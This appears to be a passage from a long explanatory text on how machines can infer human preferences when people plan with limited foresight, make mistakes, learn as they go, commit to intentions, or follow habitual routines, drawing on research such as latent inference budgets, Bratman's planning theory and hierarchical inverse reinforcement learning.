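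The plain Boltzmann model assigns each move the value of the outcome it leads to if the player continues correctly. Without discounting, a win in five moves is worth as much as a win in one. The player chose the winning move 10 times out of 20, and under this model even odds imply that winning is worth no more to them than drawing.

A depth-limited model assumes that the player looks only a certain number of moves ahead and then judges the position by how it looks. A player who sees fewer than five moves ahead sees only a lost rook in the long win. Suppose that β = 1, a win is worth 3 more than a draw to someone who wants to win, and a lost rook looks 3 worse than a draw. The probabilities of the player's choices are then as follows.

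| Hypothesis | Takes all ten quick wins | Declines all ten sacrifices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, sees at least five moves ahead | 0.62 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Doesn't care about winning | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wants to win, sees fewer than five moves ahead | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the machine assumes that the player sees everything, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the player doesn't care about winning, by about 27 million to 1, but if it allows for a short-sighted player, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the player wants to win, by about 400,000 to 1.

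These positions don't show whether the player looks one move ahead or four. To find out, the machine would need to observe the player in positions that can be won in two, three and four moves. The player might also hate losing a rook more than they like winning, and a position where winning in two moves requires giving up a rook would help test that.

### Inferring how far ahead someone looks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat the amount of computation a person does as an unknown budget and infer it together with the person's goals. Testing every possible budget is practical because many search procedures improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. For example, a search to depth 20 produces the answers for depths 1 to 19 along the way, so one search is enough to test all 20 budgets.

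They first tried this on simulated travellers in a maze with five exits of different value. Some travellers looked only one step ahead and others as many as 20. The new model predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model's estimates of β barely differed between short-sighted and far-sighted travellers. But this was an easy test, because the travellers searched in exactly the way the model assumes.

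The improvement was much smaller for human chess. Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and inferred the budgets of different groups of players from a dataset of about 75,000 moves. Their model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves. A rival model that also searched but varied how closely players stuck to their initial judgement predicted 43.77 per cent, and a model that imitated players without searching predicted 42.06 per cent.

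The inferred budgets are more informative than this small gain. They were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. The link with time on the clock partly answers the objection that researchers can assume whatever planning limits they like, because they can measure that time independently.

Kim and colleagues let foresight vary from moment to moment by combining several planners that share one reward function but look different numbers of steps ahead. The mix depends on the situation, and each planner uses a learned estimate for what lies beyond its horizon. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a mix of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth.

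In many everyday tasks, a person's actions reveal little about how they plan. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) therefore selects tasks in which people with different cognitive limits would behave differently. Similarly, positions that can be won in two or three moves would help show how far ahead the chess player plans.

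### Planners who act before they finish planning

Short-sighted planning can also put a goal permanently out of reach, as when someone leaves the house without thinking about their keys. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an early human model for such cases. One of their tests is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, where each key works only once. The imagined person plans as follows:

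1. They draw a random budget, which is the number of situations they will consider before they stop thinking. Medium budgets are the most likely.
2. They search forward from where they are, mostly exploring situations that seem close to the gem. Their sense of distance ignores locked doors.
3. When the budget runs out, they start carrying out whatever partial plan they have.
4. They think again only when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

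Someone who wants the blue gem may therefore use their first key on a door that brings them closer to it, without noticing that they needed to collect two more keys first. They then get stuck, although they wanted the blue gem all along.

To infer the goal, the machine simulates many such people, each with a guessed goal and their own plan. After each step it observes, it gives more weight to the simulated people whose plans predicted that step. From time to time it drops those who predict badly and copies those who predict well, and it can bring back a goal it dropped too early. Each gem's share of the weight is then roughly its probability under Bayes' rule.

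This method does much less computation than standard Bayesian IRL, which must first calculate the value of every state for every goal. The gem maze has about 100,000 states. On simulated routes, the new method ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time and took less than a second per step. The standard method took an average of two and a half minutes per step and did no better than guessing, because its calculation never converged.

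The researchers also tried a version of the standard method that knew in advance which states the person would visit. It was right 44 per cent of the time a quarter of the way through the route and 80 per cent of the time three quarters of the way through. So part of the new method's advantage came from faster computation rather than a better model of the person.

A comparison with eight people who watched ten routes and guessed the goal provides better evidence for the human model. The new method's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with advance knowledge. When a person turned back to fetch a second key, the standard method still favoured the wrong gem, because it treats undoing a step as ordinary random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the new method on routes produced by five real people. Three quarters of the way through, it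 ranked the right gem first 79 per cent of the time.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) added two more kinds of mistake: confusing the goal and slipping while carrying out a plan. In one test, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words and builds "paer". Human observers concluded that the person meant "pear". The Boltzmann model put more weight on words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

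The full model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in the block task. However, in the gem maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model on routes that contained only slips. In the block task, the Boltzmann model also did well when people had to undo just one or two moves. A detailed model of planning seems to matter most when a mistake is large or irreversible.

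Both papers assume a short, known list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this restriction by letting the observer propose new goals during the task. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar approach to robots that infer a person's intentions from a few demonstrations. The 2020 model also treats every goal as final, although people cope with limited computation partly by relying on familiar routines.

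### What people leave out

People also save effort by ignoring things. A driver about to overtake needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but not about one parked at the roadside. *Value-guided construal*, a theory that Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes that people plan using a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal. Its worth is

value of acting on that picture − number of objects in it

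Suppose that planning with both moving cars in mind leads to an outcome worth 10, and that leaving out the car in the passing lane lowers this to 2 because of the risk of a crash. If we subtract 1 for each car the driver considers, considering both moving cars is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Adding the parked car gives 10 − 3 = 7, and considering only the car ahead gives 2 − 1 = 1. So the driver will probably ignore the parked car.

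In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, published in October 2025, Sounak Banerjee, Ho and colleagues add habits of attention to this theory. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may automatically look out for ice, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The probability of each picture becomes

P(picture) ∝ exp(worth of the picture + bias towards the objects in it)

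The machine has data on how the person drives but not on which picture they have in mind. For each possible picture, it multiplies the probability of that picture by the probability that someone with that picture in mind would drive that way, and adds up the results. It then searches for the biases that make the observed driving most likely. The researchers give it the driver's reward function in advance, so it infers what the driver tends to overlook, not what they want.

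Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the machine 125 trips by each. It estimated biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their biases, so their driving provides little evidence of those biases.

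They then tested whether standard IRL could explain inattention as a preference. For a driver who tended to ignore ice, they let IRL add a reward for driving on it and vary the levels of random error and discounting. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this scenario to show that such failures can happen, so it isn't evidence of how common they are.

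For a more realistic test, they used ten road scenes from a public dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo. In each scene, a driver had to give way, merge or change lanes, and overlooking the wrong car could cause a crash. A neural network drove one car, while the others followed their recorded paths. The researchers simulated limited attention by hiding all but one of the other cars from the network. The attention biases depended on where each car was relative to the driver's direction of travel, which way it was heading, and whether it was getting closer.

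In a simulation of 215 drivers, each with different biases, the machine reliably recovered those biases from 80 nine-second trips per driver (12 minutes of driving). The estimates were worse with less data. The calculation took about three and a half minutes per driver on a laptop.

The Waymo recordings make the traffic realistic, but every driver whose biases the machine inferred was simulated with the same model of attention that the machine assumed. Each simulated driver also kept the same picture of the road for the whole trip, whereas a real driver would update it on noticing a child stepping into the road. The researchers say that tests on human behaviour are an important next step, and they leave inferring rewards and attention together to later work. Until the method can infer both, it can't tell whether a driver who crossed the ice failed to notice it or didn't mind it.

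### People who are still learning

The models so far assume that the person already knows how much they would like each outcome. But someone new to a streaming service may try several kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a machine can infer from such a person's choices. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was, while the machine sees only the choices.

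The answer depends on what the machine assumes about how people learn. One option is to assume only that the person is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward they have missed by not choosing the best option from the start:

regret after T choices = T × (reward of the best option) − (total reward received)

A no-regret learner's average regret per choice falls towards zero. This definition doesn't specify how the person learns, so it covers many kinds of people.

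Under this assumption, the machine can predict that the person most prefers whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the machine acts on these predictions, its total regret is at most 1 more than the person's. The same approach works when the best choice depends on the situation, as long as the machine remembers the person's last choice in each situation.

But the machine can't infer much else. Suppose a diner orders soup every day from a menu of soup, pasta and salad. They would have no regret if soup were worth 1 and the other dishes 0, or if they liked all three equally. Both explanations predict soup every day, so more data will never separate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards themselves, which the machine would need in order to suggest another dish if the kitchen ran out of soup.

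The machine can infer more if it assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses according to their current estimates of how much they like each option, and these estimates approach the truth over time. Because they still sometimes choose options they like less, the machine can count the choices so far and calculate the rewards from the odds. If β = 1 and the diner has ordered soup 60 times, pasta 30 times and salad 10 times, soup is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than pasta, and pasta is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than salad.

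The early, exploratory choices bias these estimates, but their effect shrinks as more choices come in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error, with one part for the machine's uncertainty about how the person chooses and another for the person's uncertainty about their own tastes. If the person learns at a typical rate and keeps trying every option, the machine's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely tries some options.

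The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β. If the diner orders salad because the waiter recommends it, the machine will overestimate how much they like salad. The researchers also point out that their learner lacks the limits on thinking that real people have, and they leave combining the two to future work.

With a better model of how someone learns, a machine may infer more about preferences from their early choices than from an expert's. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, each of which produces an apple half the time and a banana the other half. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably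 likes apples.

Giles and Chan also simulated learners in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4 per cent chance of being right. When the machine's model wrongly treated a learner's behaviour as fixed, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent, even after 181 attempts at the task. When the model included learning but got some details of the process wrong, that probability was often above 20 per cent.

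The machine's errors were largest for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. This is harder to do with a film recommender, because its users are still discovering their tastes while it infers them.

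## Separating commitments from desires

People's preferences are easy to misread when they have already decided what to do, even if they know exactly what they like. Suppose someone chooses a play over a piano concert, then learns on the way to the theatre that a string quartet is performing nearby. They would enjoy the quartet more, but they go to the play. Even with complete information about their desires, a machine would have predicted the quartet, so it has to treat the choice as a random error or raise its estimate of how much they like plays. Both explanations are wrong, because the person settled how to spend the evening before hearing about the quartet and never compared it with the play.

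### Intentions as parts of plans

This adapts a case from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Philosophers have often explained intention as a combination of desire and belief. On that view, someone who raises an arm intending to hail a cab simply wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will bring one. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman instead treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which people settle early and fill in later. People need such plans because they have little time to think at the moment of action and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

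His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having formed it, he must work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. The intention and his other plans together rule out some options. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he is meeting an old friend then, so he considers only a cab or a bus afterwards and weighs speed and convenience against cost. He also tends not to reconsider the intention. If he kept asking himself whether to fly home at all, his spouse could not plan to meet him when he lands.

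Bratman's theory suggests which options belong in the Boltzmann formula. If the traveller takes the cab, that is evidence of how he values speed against money, but not of how he feels about the limousine, which he might have liked best. A machine that includes the limousine among his options will infer that he dislikes limousines.

### A formal rule for keeping a goal

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of this theory into logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They define a commitment by the conditions under which a person can drop it. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) give in *On Acting Together*, a person has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if:

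1. they believe that p is not yet true;
2. they want p to be true at some point;
3. they go on wanting it until they believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) uses an example to show why the belief matters. Amelia intends to donate an old coat but can't find it, because her mother has already put it in the donation box. Not knowing the coat is inside, Amelia takes the box to the donation centre, so she gives the coat away as she wanted to, but not intentionally.

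The definition doesn't compare p with any alternative, so a better option is not in itself a reason to stop. Whether the theatregoer should turn back depends on q, their reason for going. If they were going because they wanted a night out, that reason still holds when they hear about the quartet, and they carry on. If they were going because the play was the best thing on that evening, that reason no longer holds and the commitment ends. Their behaviour up to that point fits both reasons, and a machine can't observe q directly.

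The logic also has some odd consequences. As Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh showed that it doesn't let an agent intend an action it has just completed, because the agent must believe its goal is not yet true. Singh also argued that the theory makes some goals come about even if the agent never tries to achieve them. Creel's thesis proposes repairs. Bridewell's broader criticism is that a system built to follow a theory of how intelligent agents should behave need not describe how people do behave.

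### Carrying on when something better turns up

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an agent that normally ignores options incompatible with its plans. A filter override allows an option to be considered despite the conflict if it meets certain conditions, such as a large saving. They illustrate the design with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which sets off to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display.

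| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, a new tube costs far more |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain isn't worth the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
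| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In all of the last three cases, an observer sees Rosie install the tube it brought. That doesn't show which tube Rosie would have preferred after comparing them. No setting of the override gives good results every time, because the more readily Rosie reconsiders, the fewer good opportunities it misses but the more time it wastes.

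### Giving up a plan

Abandoning a plan is equally ambiguous. When Rosie turns up the contrast, it drops the plan to replace the tube but still has the goal of fixing the display. Someone who stops going to a gym because it has closed may want to be fit as much as ever, and Bratman and colleagues expect such a person to start planning again when an opportunity arises. In other cases the plan ends because the desire has gone, or because the person lacks the willpower to carry it out, as with many New Year's resolutions. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, points out that people also abandon plans without reconsidering them. The events just before someone stops, and whether they look for another way to reach the same end, are therefore better evidence of what they want than stopping itself.

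### Commitment and sunk costs

Persistence can also look like the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of money or effort that is already gone. Suppose the theatregoer has a ticket they can't return. They may go to the play because they settled the matter and haven't reopened it, or because they think missing it would waste the money. One way to tell these apart is to change what they paid. If the ticket was free, a commitment should hold just as well, but there is no sunk cost. Another way is to tell them about the quartet and offer to make the arrangements. This gives someone who was merely committed a good reason to reconsider, but someone who doesn't want to waste the money has the same reason to go as before.

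In Bratman's version, the person arrives at the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than they expected. If they buy one without thinking again, sunk costs can't be the explanation, because they haven't paid anything yet.

### Is it just a switching cost?

Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to stick to a plan that one would have dropped on reconsidering it. Suppose the quartet would be worth 3 more than the play, but the effort of finding the hall, checking for seats and rearranging dinner would subtract 4. Sticking with the play is then the better choice. Deciding whether to reconsider also takes thought, so people can't usually work this out each time. They rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges a habit by how well it serves the person's desires in the long run. When switching is obviously worth the trouble, though, he thinks the person should reconsider, because "reasonable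 stability" is different from stubbornness.

Commitment can be modelled as an ordinary preference plus a switching cost. On this model, the theatregoer prefers the quartet, but by less than the switching cost of 4. Bratman accepts that reconsidering has costs but thinks they only partly explain commitment. A person known to keep lunch appointments gets more invitations, and someone who trusts themselves to finish a book can justify the early sacrifices. These benefits come from being reliable in general, so adding up the costs of one change of plan leaves them out.

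The philosopher Robert Audi defends a more radical view, that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff explains that this implies that if you form the intention to mow a lawn, you come to want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. Mintoff objects that such accounts break familiar links, including the one between what people judge best and the evidence they have. Deciding to mow a lawn isn't evidence that mowing it is worthwhile. A machine that adopted Audi's view might conclude that you love mowing and arrange for you to do more of it.

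The difference between a switching cost and a commitment matters to an assistant. If the theatregoer sticks with the play only because changing plans is tiring, the assistant can help by changing the plans for them. That won't help if a friend is waiting in the foyer, because the theatregoer would still be breaking a commitment to the friend.

### Two restaurants, equally good

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people form commitments unprompted, even when commitment can only lower their score. Participants steered a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, aiming to use as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions. The researchers compared the participants with a simulated player that valued both restaurants equally and chose each step by the Boltzmann rule. This player doesn't favour a restaurant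 just because it was already heading there, however noisy its choices are.

In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, knowing that the character had a 10 per cent chance of drifting to a nearby square at each step. In the last round, the researchers controlled the drift. As soon as a participant moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program moved the character one square the opposite way. The restaurants had been equally far away, so the chosen one was now two steps farther than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 participants went to their original choice, while the simulated player did so in none of 50 runs. In earlier rounds, some random drifts left both restaurants equally far away. People then kept to their original choice 30 times out of 41, and the simulated player 26 times out of 52.

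Sunk costs don't easily explain this. Before the drift, each step had brought the character closer to both restaurants or to neither, so switching wouldn't have wasted any of those steps. But by Bratman's standard, some participants may have been stubborn, because it is easy to see on an open grid which restaurant is closer. Or they may not have looked again, as his theory leads us to expect of people who have settled a question.

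If a machine explained the 70 per cent as a preference, it would have to infer that the original restaurant was worth more than the other. When each step reduces utility by 1 and β = 1, the difference would be 2 + ln(70/30) = 2.85. The difference depends on β but is always more than 2. The machine would infer this preference for whichever restaurant each person approached first, although the restaurants were equally desirable.

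The second experiment added barriers that formed a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant, while an equally short path kept both within reach. Twenty students played 289 rounds. They chose the path to a single restaurant 65 per cent of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. The simulated player had no preference between the paths. In the final round, a controlled drift left both restaurants equally far away. Nineteen of the 20 students kept to their original choice, while the simulated player did so in 11 of 20 runs.

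Students who started at the crossroads or one step away chose the closed path slightly less than half the time, but this could have been chance. The pattern was clearer in an online replication, where 31 people chose the closed path 64 per cent of the time after four steps but only 34 per cent when they started at the crossroads. People who hadn't yet made up their minds seemed to keep their options open. Another 30 people played on maps with the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved so that both paths stayed open. They had no clear preference, so the layout of the barriers doesn't explain the result.

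The third experiment resembled the video game Pac-Man. The screen always showed two dots, and when the player ate one, a new one appeared elsewhere. Over 315 rounds, 20 students tended to choose the dot that was already there over the new one. When both were equally far away, the odds of choosing the old dot were 1.34 to 1, a probability of about 57 per cent. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, they chose it 17 per cent of the time if it was old and 4 per cent if it was new. At equal distances, they also started moving sooner towards old dots (after 353 milliseconds) than new ones (405). Cheng and colleagues conclude that people had planned to eat the second dot before they reached the first. However, a new dot also takes time to notice, which could explain part of both results.

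### What the games imply about switching costs

A switching cost could explain the first experiment, but it would have to exceed two steps. In the third experiment, the fitted curve implies that people were indifferent when the old dot was about 0.8 of a step farther away. The switching cost therefore seems to depend on how far a plan has advanced, or on the task, so a modeller can't measure it once and use it everywhere.

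The choice at the crossroads is harder to explain this way, because neither path required anyone to switch. Cheng and colleagues also consider whether people take the closed path to save effort. People who started at the crossroads preferred the open path, which counts against this explanation, because the closed path would have left them with only one restaurant to think about too. The researchers also cite a study in which adults and young children chose between helping a hungry kitten and a lost one. Most kept to their choice even after it became the more demanding one, although there was hardly anything to plan. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people commit partly to make themselves predictable, and in a follow-up study participants persisted more when someone was watching.

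A cost-based explanation could still hold if flexibility is valuable before a decision and a burden afterwards. That is plausible, but such a model has to track whether the person has decided, and what they chose.

### A hidden variable for the current intention

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) infer intentions without tracking earlier decisions. They judge whether a driving program was trying to reach an outcome, such as a collision, by comparing its chance of reaching that outcome with the lowest and highest chances possible. Their basic method assumes that the program's actions depend only on the current state. That assumption doesn't hold for the people in the navigation games, who went different ways from the same square depending on where they had been heading.

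A human model can allow for this by adding a hidden variable g, the person's current intention:

P(action | state, g) ∝ exp(β · value of the action for achieving g)

It also needs a rule for when the person drops g. In a simple version, the person reconsiders with probability h at each step and, if they do, chooses a new intention from all the available options by the Boltzmann rule. Following Cohen and Levesque, h is 1 once the person believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. Otherwise h is small, but rises when something like an unexpected ticket price gives them reason to reconsider. The machine doesn't observe g, so it has to consider every intention the person might have had and add up the probabilities.

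The value of h determines how much a machine can learn about preferences from persistence. In Russell's hour-long interview, one hypothesis is that he likes being interviewed enough to choose it over trading stocks 70 per cent of the time, and another is that he has no preference. If the machine treats each of the 60 minutes as a fresh choice (h = 1), the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are (0.7/0.5)⁶⁰, or nearly 600 million to 1. If it assumes he decided once and never reconsidered (h = 0), they are only 1.4 to 1. If it assumes a 5 per cent chance of reconsidering each minute (h = 0.05), they are about 2.6 to 1.

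Estimating h requires data on what people do after setting out for different goals. After a drift, someone who simply prefers one restaurant will tend to end up there regardless of where they were heading before, while a committed person will tend to end up at the place they first set out for.

This model reproduces persistence but not the preference for the closed path, because both paths lead equally well to the intended restaurant. Cheng and colleagues propose that people infer their own goal from their first moves and then act on that inference, so a slight leaning becomes a firm intention. The model also allows only one intention at a time, whereas Bratman's traveller intends to fly home and, as part of that, to find a cab.

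## Inferring preferences when people plan through subgoals

Most activities have more layers than finding a cab to catch a flight. In Russell's example, someone writing an essay is also working on its introduction and on a single word, and people are usually partway through several overlapping hierarchies like this. Russell thinks a machine probably needs to know a good deal about these hierarchies to understand what people do.

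### Options

Researchers usually model these layers as options. An option is a routine with three parts: the states in which a person can start it, a policy for what to do while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability that the routine ends there. Sutton, Precup and Singh set out this definition in 1999, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of planning with hierarchies, still uses the same three parts. The chance of reconsidering an intention, h, works like a simple stopping rule.

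Part of the essay hierarchy might look like this:

| Option | Can start when | Policy | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | The writer has a topic | Choose a subtask, such as reading or writing the introduction | The essay is finished or the writer gives it up |
| Write the introduction | The writer knows roughly what to argue | Choose the next word | The introduction is complete |
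| Type a word | The writer has chosen the word | Press the keys in order | The last letter is on the screen |

The options are nested because one option's policy chooses among other options. A single keystroke is also an option, which always stops after one step.

This structure determines which alternatives the machine should compare. If the writer types "however", the alternatives are other words, so the choice is evidence of what they want the sentence to mean. It is little evidence that they prefer writing to trading stocks, because they made that choice when they started the essay.

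### The detour past work

Hierarchies also affect inference because a familiar routine is often not the best way to do something. Suppose a driver always goes to a certain shop via their workplace. This route costs 6 in time and fuel, while a direct route costs 4. A flat learner is a machine whose model of the human has no routines, so it compares the two routes by the Boltzmann rule. With β = 1, it calculates that a driver who cares only about cost is e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely to take the direct route than the detour.

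Under a second reward function, driving past work is worth 4 to the driver. The detour then has a total reward of −2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as the direct route. Each observed detour multiplies the odds in favour of this reward function by 7.4. Five detours multiply them by about 22,000, so the flat learner infers that the driver enjoys the detour.

A learner that models the routine "go to work" can avoid this mistake. Suppose the driver considers only familiar routines. They can drive to the shop via work, at a cost of 6, or via the station, at a cost of 9. A driver who cares only about cost goes via work with probability 0.95, and one who also enjoys that road does so with probability 0.999. Five detours now multiply the odds that the driver likes the road by only 1.3, so they provide almost no evidence either way.

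Some drivers, though, know the direct route and go past work for the view. An assistant could find out whether a driver is one of them by mentioning the direct route. A driver who was following a routine then has a reason to switch, but one who likes the view does not.

### Adding up the possible routines

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning. They model a person as applying the Boltzmann rule to options as well as to single actions.

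Single actions still count as options, so the driver can navigate street by street. But that takes many separate choices, any of which can go wrong, and the value of each option takes into account the mistakes the person is likely to make later. A routine takes only one choice, and people carry out a well-practised routine reliably, so a familiar route can be worth choosing even if it is somewhat longer.

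The machine observes the streets the driver takes, but not the options they choose. For each reward function it considers, it works out the probability of the trip as follows:

1. It calculates the value of every option in every state for someone with that reward function.
2. It goes through the trip from the beginning and lists every sequence of options that could have produced it. At each point, it looks for options that could account for the next few moves and then stop.
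3. It weights each sequence by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of the choices in it. If an option involves some randomness, it also multiplies by the probability that the option would produce exactly the observed moves.
4. It adds up the results for all the sequences.

The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to combine this total with the prior. When there are too many reward functions to test individually, it uses a method adapted from Ramachandran and Amir, a random walk among the functions that spends more time on the more probable ones.

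Suppose the driver takes six streets, the first five of which lead to work, and can start the routine "go to work" only at home. Two sequences of options fit the trip: the routine followed by the sixth street, or six streets chosen one at a time. Suppose also that, under one reward function, the driver starts the routine at home with probability 0.3 and chooses just the first street towards work with probability 0.1. At every later junction, the driver chooses the observed street with probability 0.8.

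| Option sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to work", then one street | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Six single streets | 0.1 × 0.8⁵ | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.27 |

Most of the total comes from the routine. A flat learner considers only the six single streets, so it gives the trip a low probability and favours reward functions with some hidden attraction along the way.

### Taxi drivers and Wikipedia players

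Cundy and Filan first tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi driver. The driver collects a passenger from one of four landmarks on a five-by-five grid and takes them to their destination. Most moves carry a penalty of 1, but entering certain cells, up to five of them, carries none, perhaps because they have little traffic or are pleasant to drive through. The algorithm has to infer which cells these are. The driver knows two routines that each end next to a landmark instead of at it, so on some trips the driver overshoots and comes back.

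The algorithm was given the driver's routines, and it still assigned high probability to the true reward function as the number of observed trips rose to five, while the flat learner's probability for that function fell towards zero. This was an easy test for the new algorithm because the driver planned exactly as its model assumed.

Cundy and Filan tested their model on real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another, the target, in as few clicks as possible. They used the first few clicks to predict the target. Because the game assigns the target, they could check the predictions, which is rarely possible when inferring preferences. They gave their model routines for reaching the articles that appeared most often in other games, such as United States, Europe and Earth.

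The model fitted best with about 150 routines. Cundy and Filan find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. Adding the routines raised the model's average accuracy in identifying a player's target from 62 to 66 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, because each test compared the true target with one other article the same number of clicks away. The improvement is modest, but the model used only the links between articles, not their content. It did about as well as an earlier method based on similarity between topics, and worse than the best method that used hand-picked features. The researchers left out games in which players used the back button, so the result doesn't cover people who noticed a wrong turn and went back.

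In both tests, the researchers chose the routines in advance. They then returned to the taxi example and specified only that the driver had up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. That leaves about 700 possible sets of routines. After five trips, the machine assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the flat learner assigned it less than 0.03. These figures assume that the machine has the correct β.

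### Subgoals that belong to the task

The driver might also go past work because they have something to do there. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) studied how people infer subgoals within a task. In its imaginary warehouse, workers deliver items to three destinations. There are nine items in three rows, and each job has one or more lists of items to collect. Each list has at most one item from each row. A worker follows one list per trip, but can pick up other items that don't make the route longer. After watching eight trips, an observer has to work out how many lists the job has and what is on them.

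A worker who passes an item on the shortest route may have come for it or may just have been going that way. A detour past the item is much stronger evidence that the worker came for it. In the model, workers head for each item on their list in turn and choose each step by the Boltzmann rule, with β = 6 and a penalty of 2 per step. A move that wastes a step is then at least e¹², or about 160,000, times less likely than the best move, so a detour almost always leads the model to add an item to the list.

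The model infers the number of lists from the trips. It starts with a separate list for each trip, then goes through the trips one at a time, assigning each to an existing list or a new one. The prior probability of joining a list is proportional to the number of other trips that use it, and that of starting a new list is proportional to a small constant, 0.015. If the other seven trips share a list, the odds against a new one are 7 to 0.015, or about 470 to 1, before the model accounts for the route. After assigning the trips, it redraws the items on each list to fit the trips assigned to it, and it repeats the process thousands of times.

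Across 22 jobs, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.973 with those of 29 people, compared with 0.644 for a version that treated each trip separately. In one job, every trip included a detour to item 5, and both the people and the model inferred a list containing only that item. The other models added unnecessary lists.

In a simulation, a helper that had learned the lists from a few trips could fetch an item for the worker, and did almost as well as one that knew the lists from the start. But the warehouse allows only 63 lists, and most everyday tasks have far more possible subgoals.

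Cundy and Filan point out that their model assumes people create subgoals to make planning easier, even if this sometimes takes them out of their way, whereas Nakahashi and colleagues assume that subgoals belong to the task. The difference affects what an assistant should do. It could offer to help a driver who has an errand at work, but should show the direct route to one who is only following a routine. An errand is easy to check for, because the driver would stop at work.

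### The cost of considering every sequence

Listing every sequence of options becomes impractical as trips get longer. If an option could cover any stretch of a trip, a person might have switched options after any move but the last. A trip of n moves could then divide into options in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 32 for the driver's six streets and 524,288 for 20 moves. Cundy and Filan left out the few Wikispeedia games longer than 20 steps because of computational difficulties. They considered dropping unlikely sequences early, but warned that this requires great confidence in the human model.

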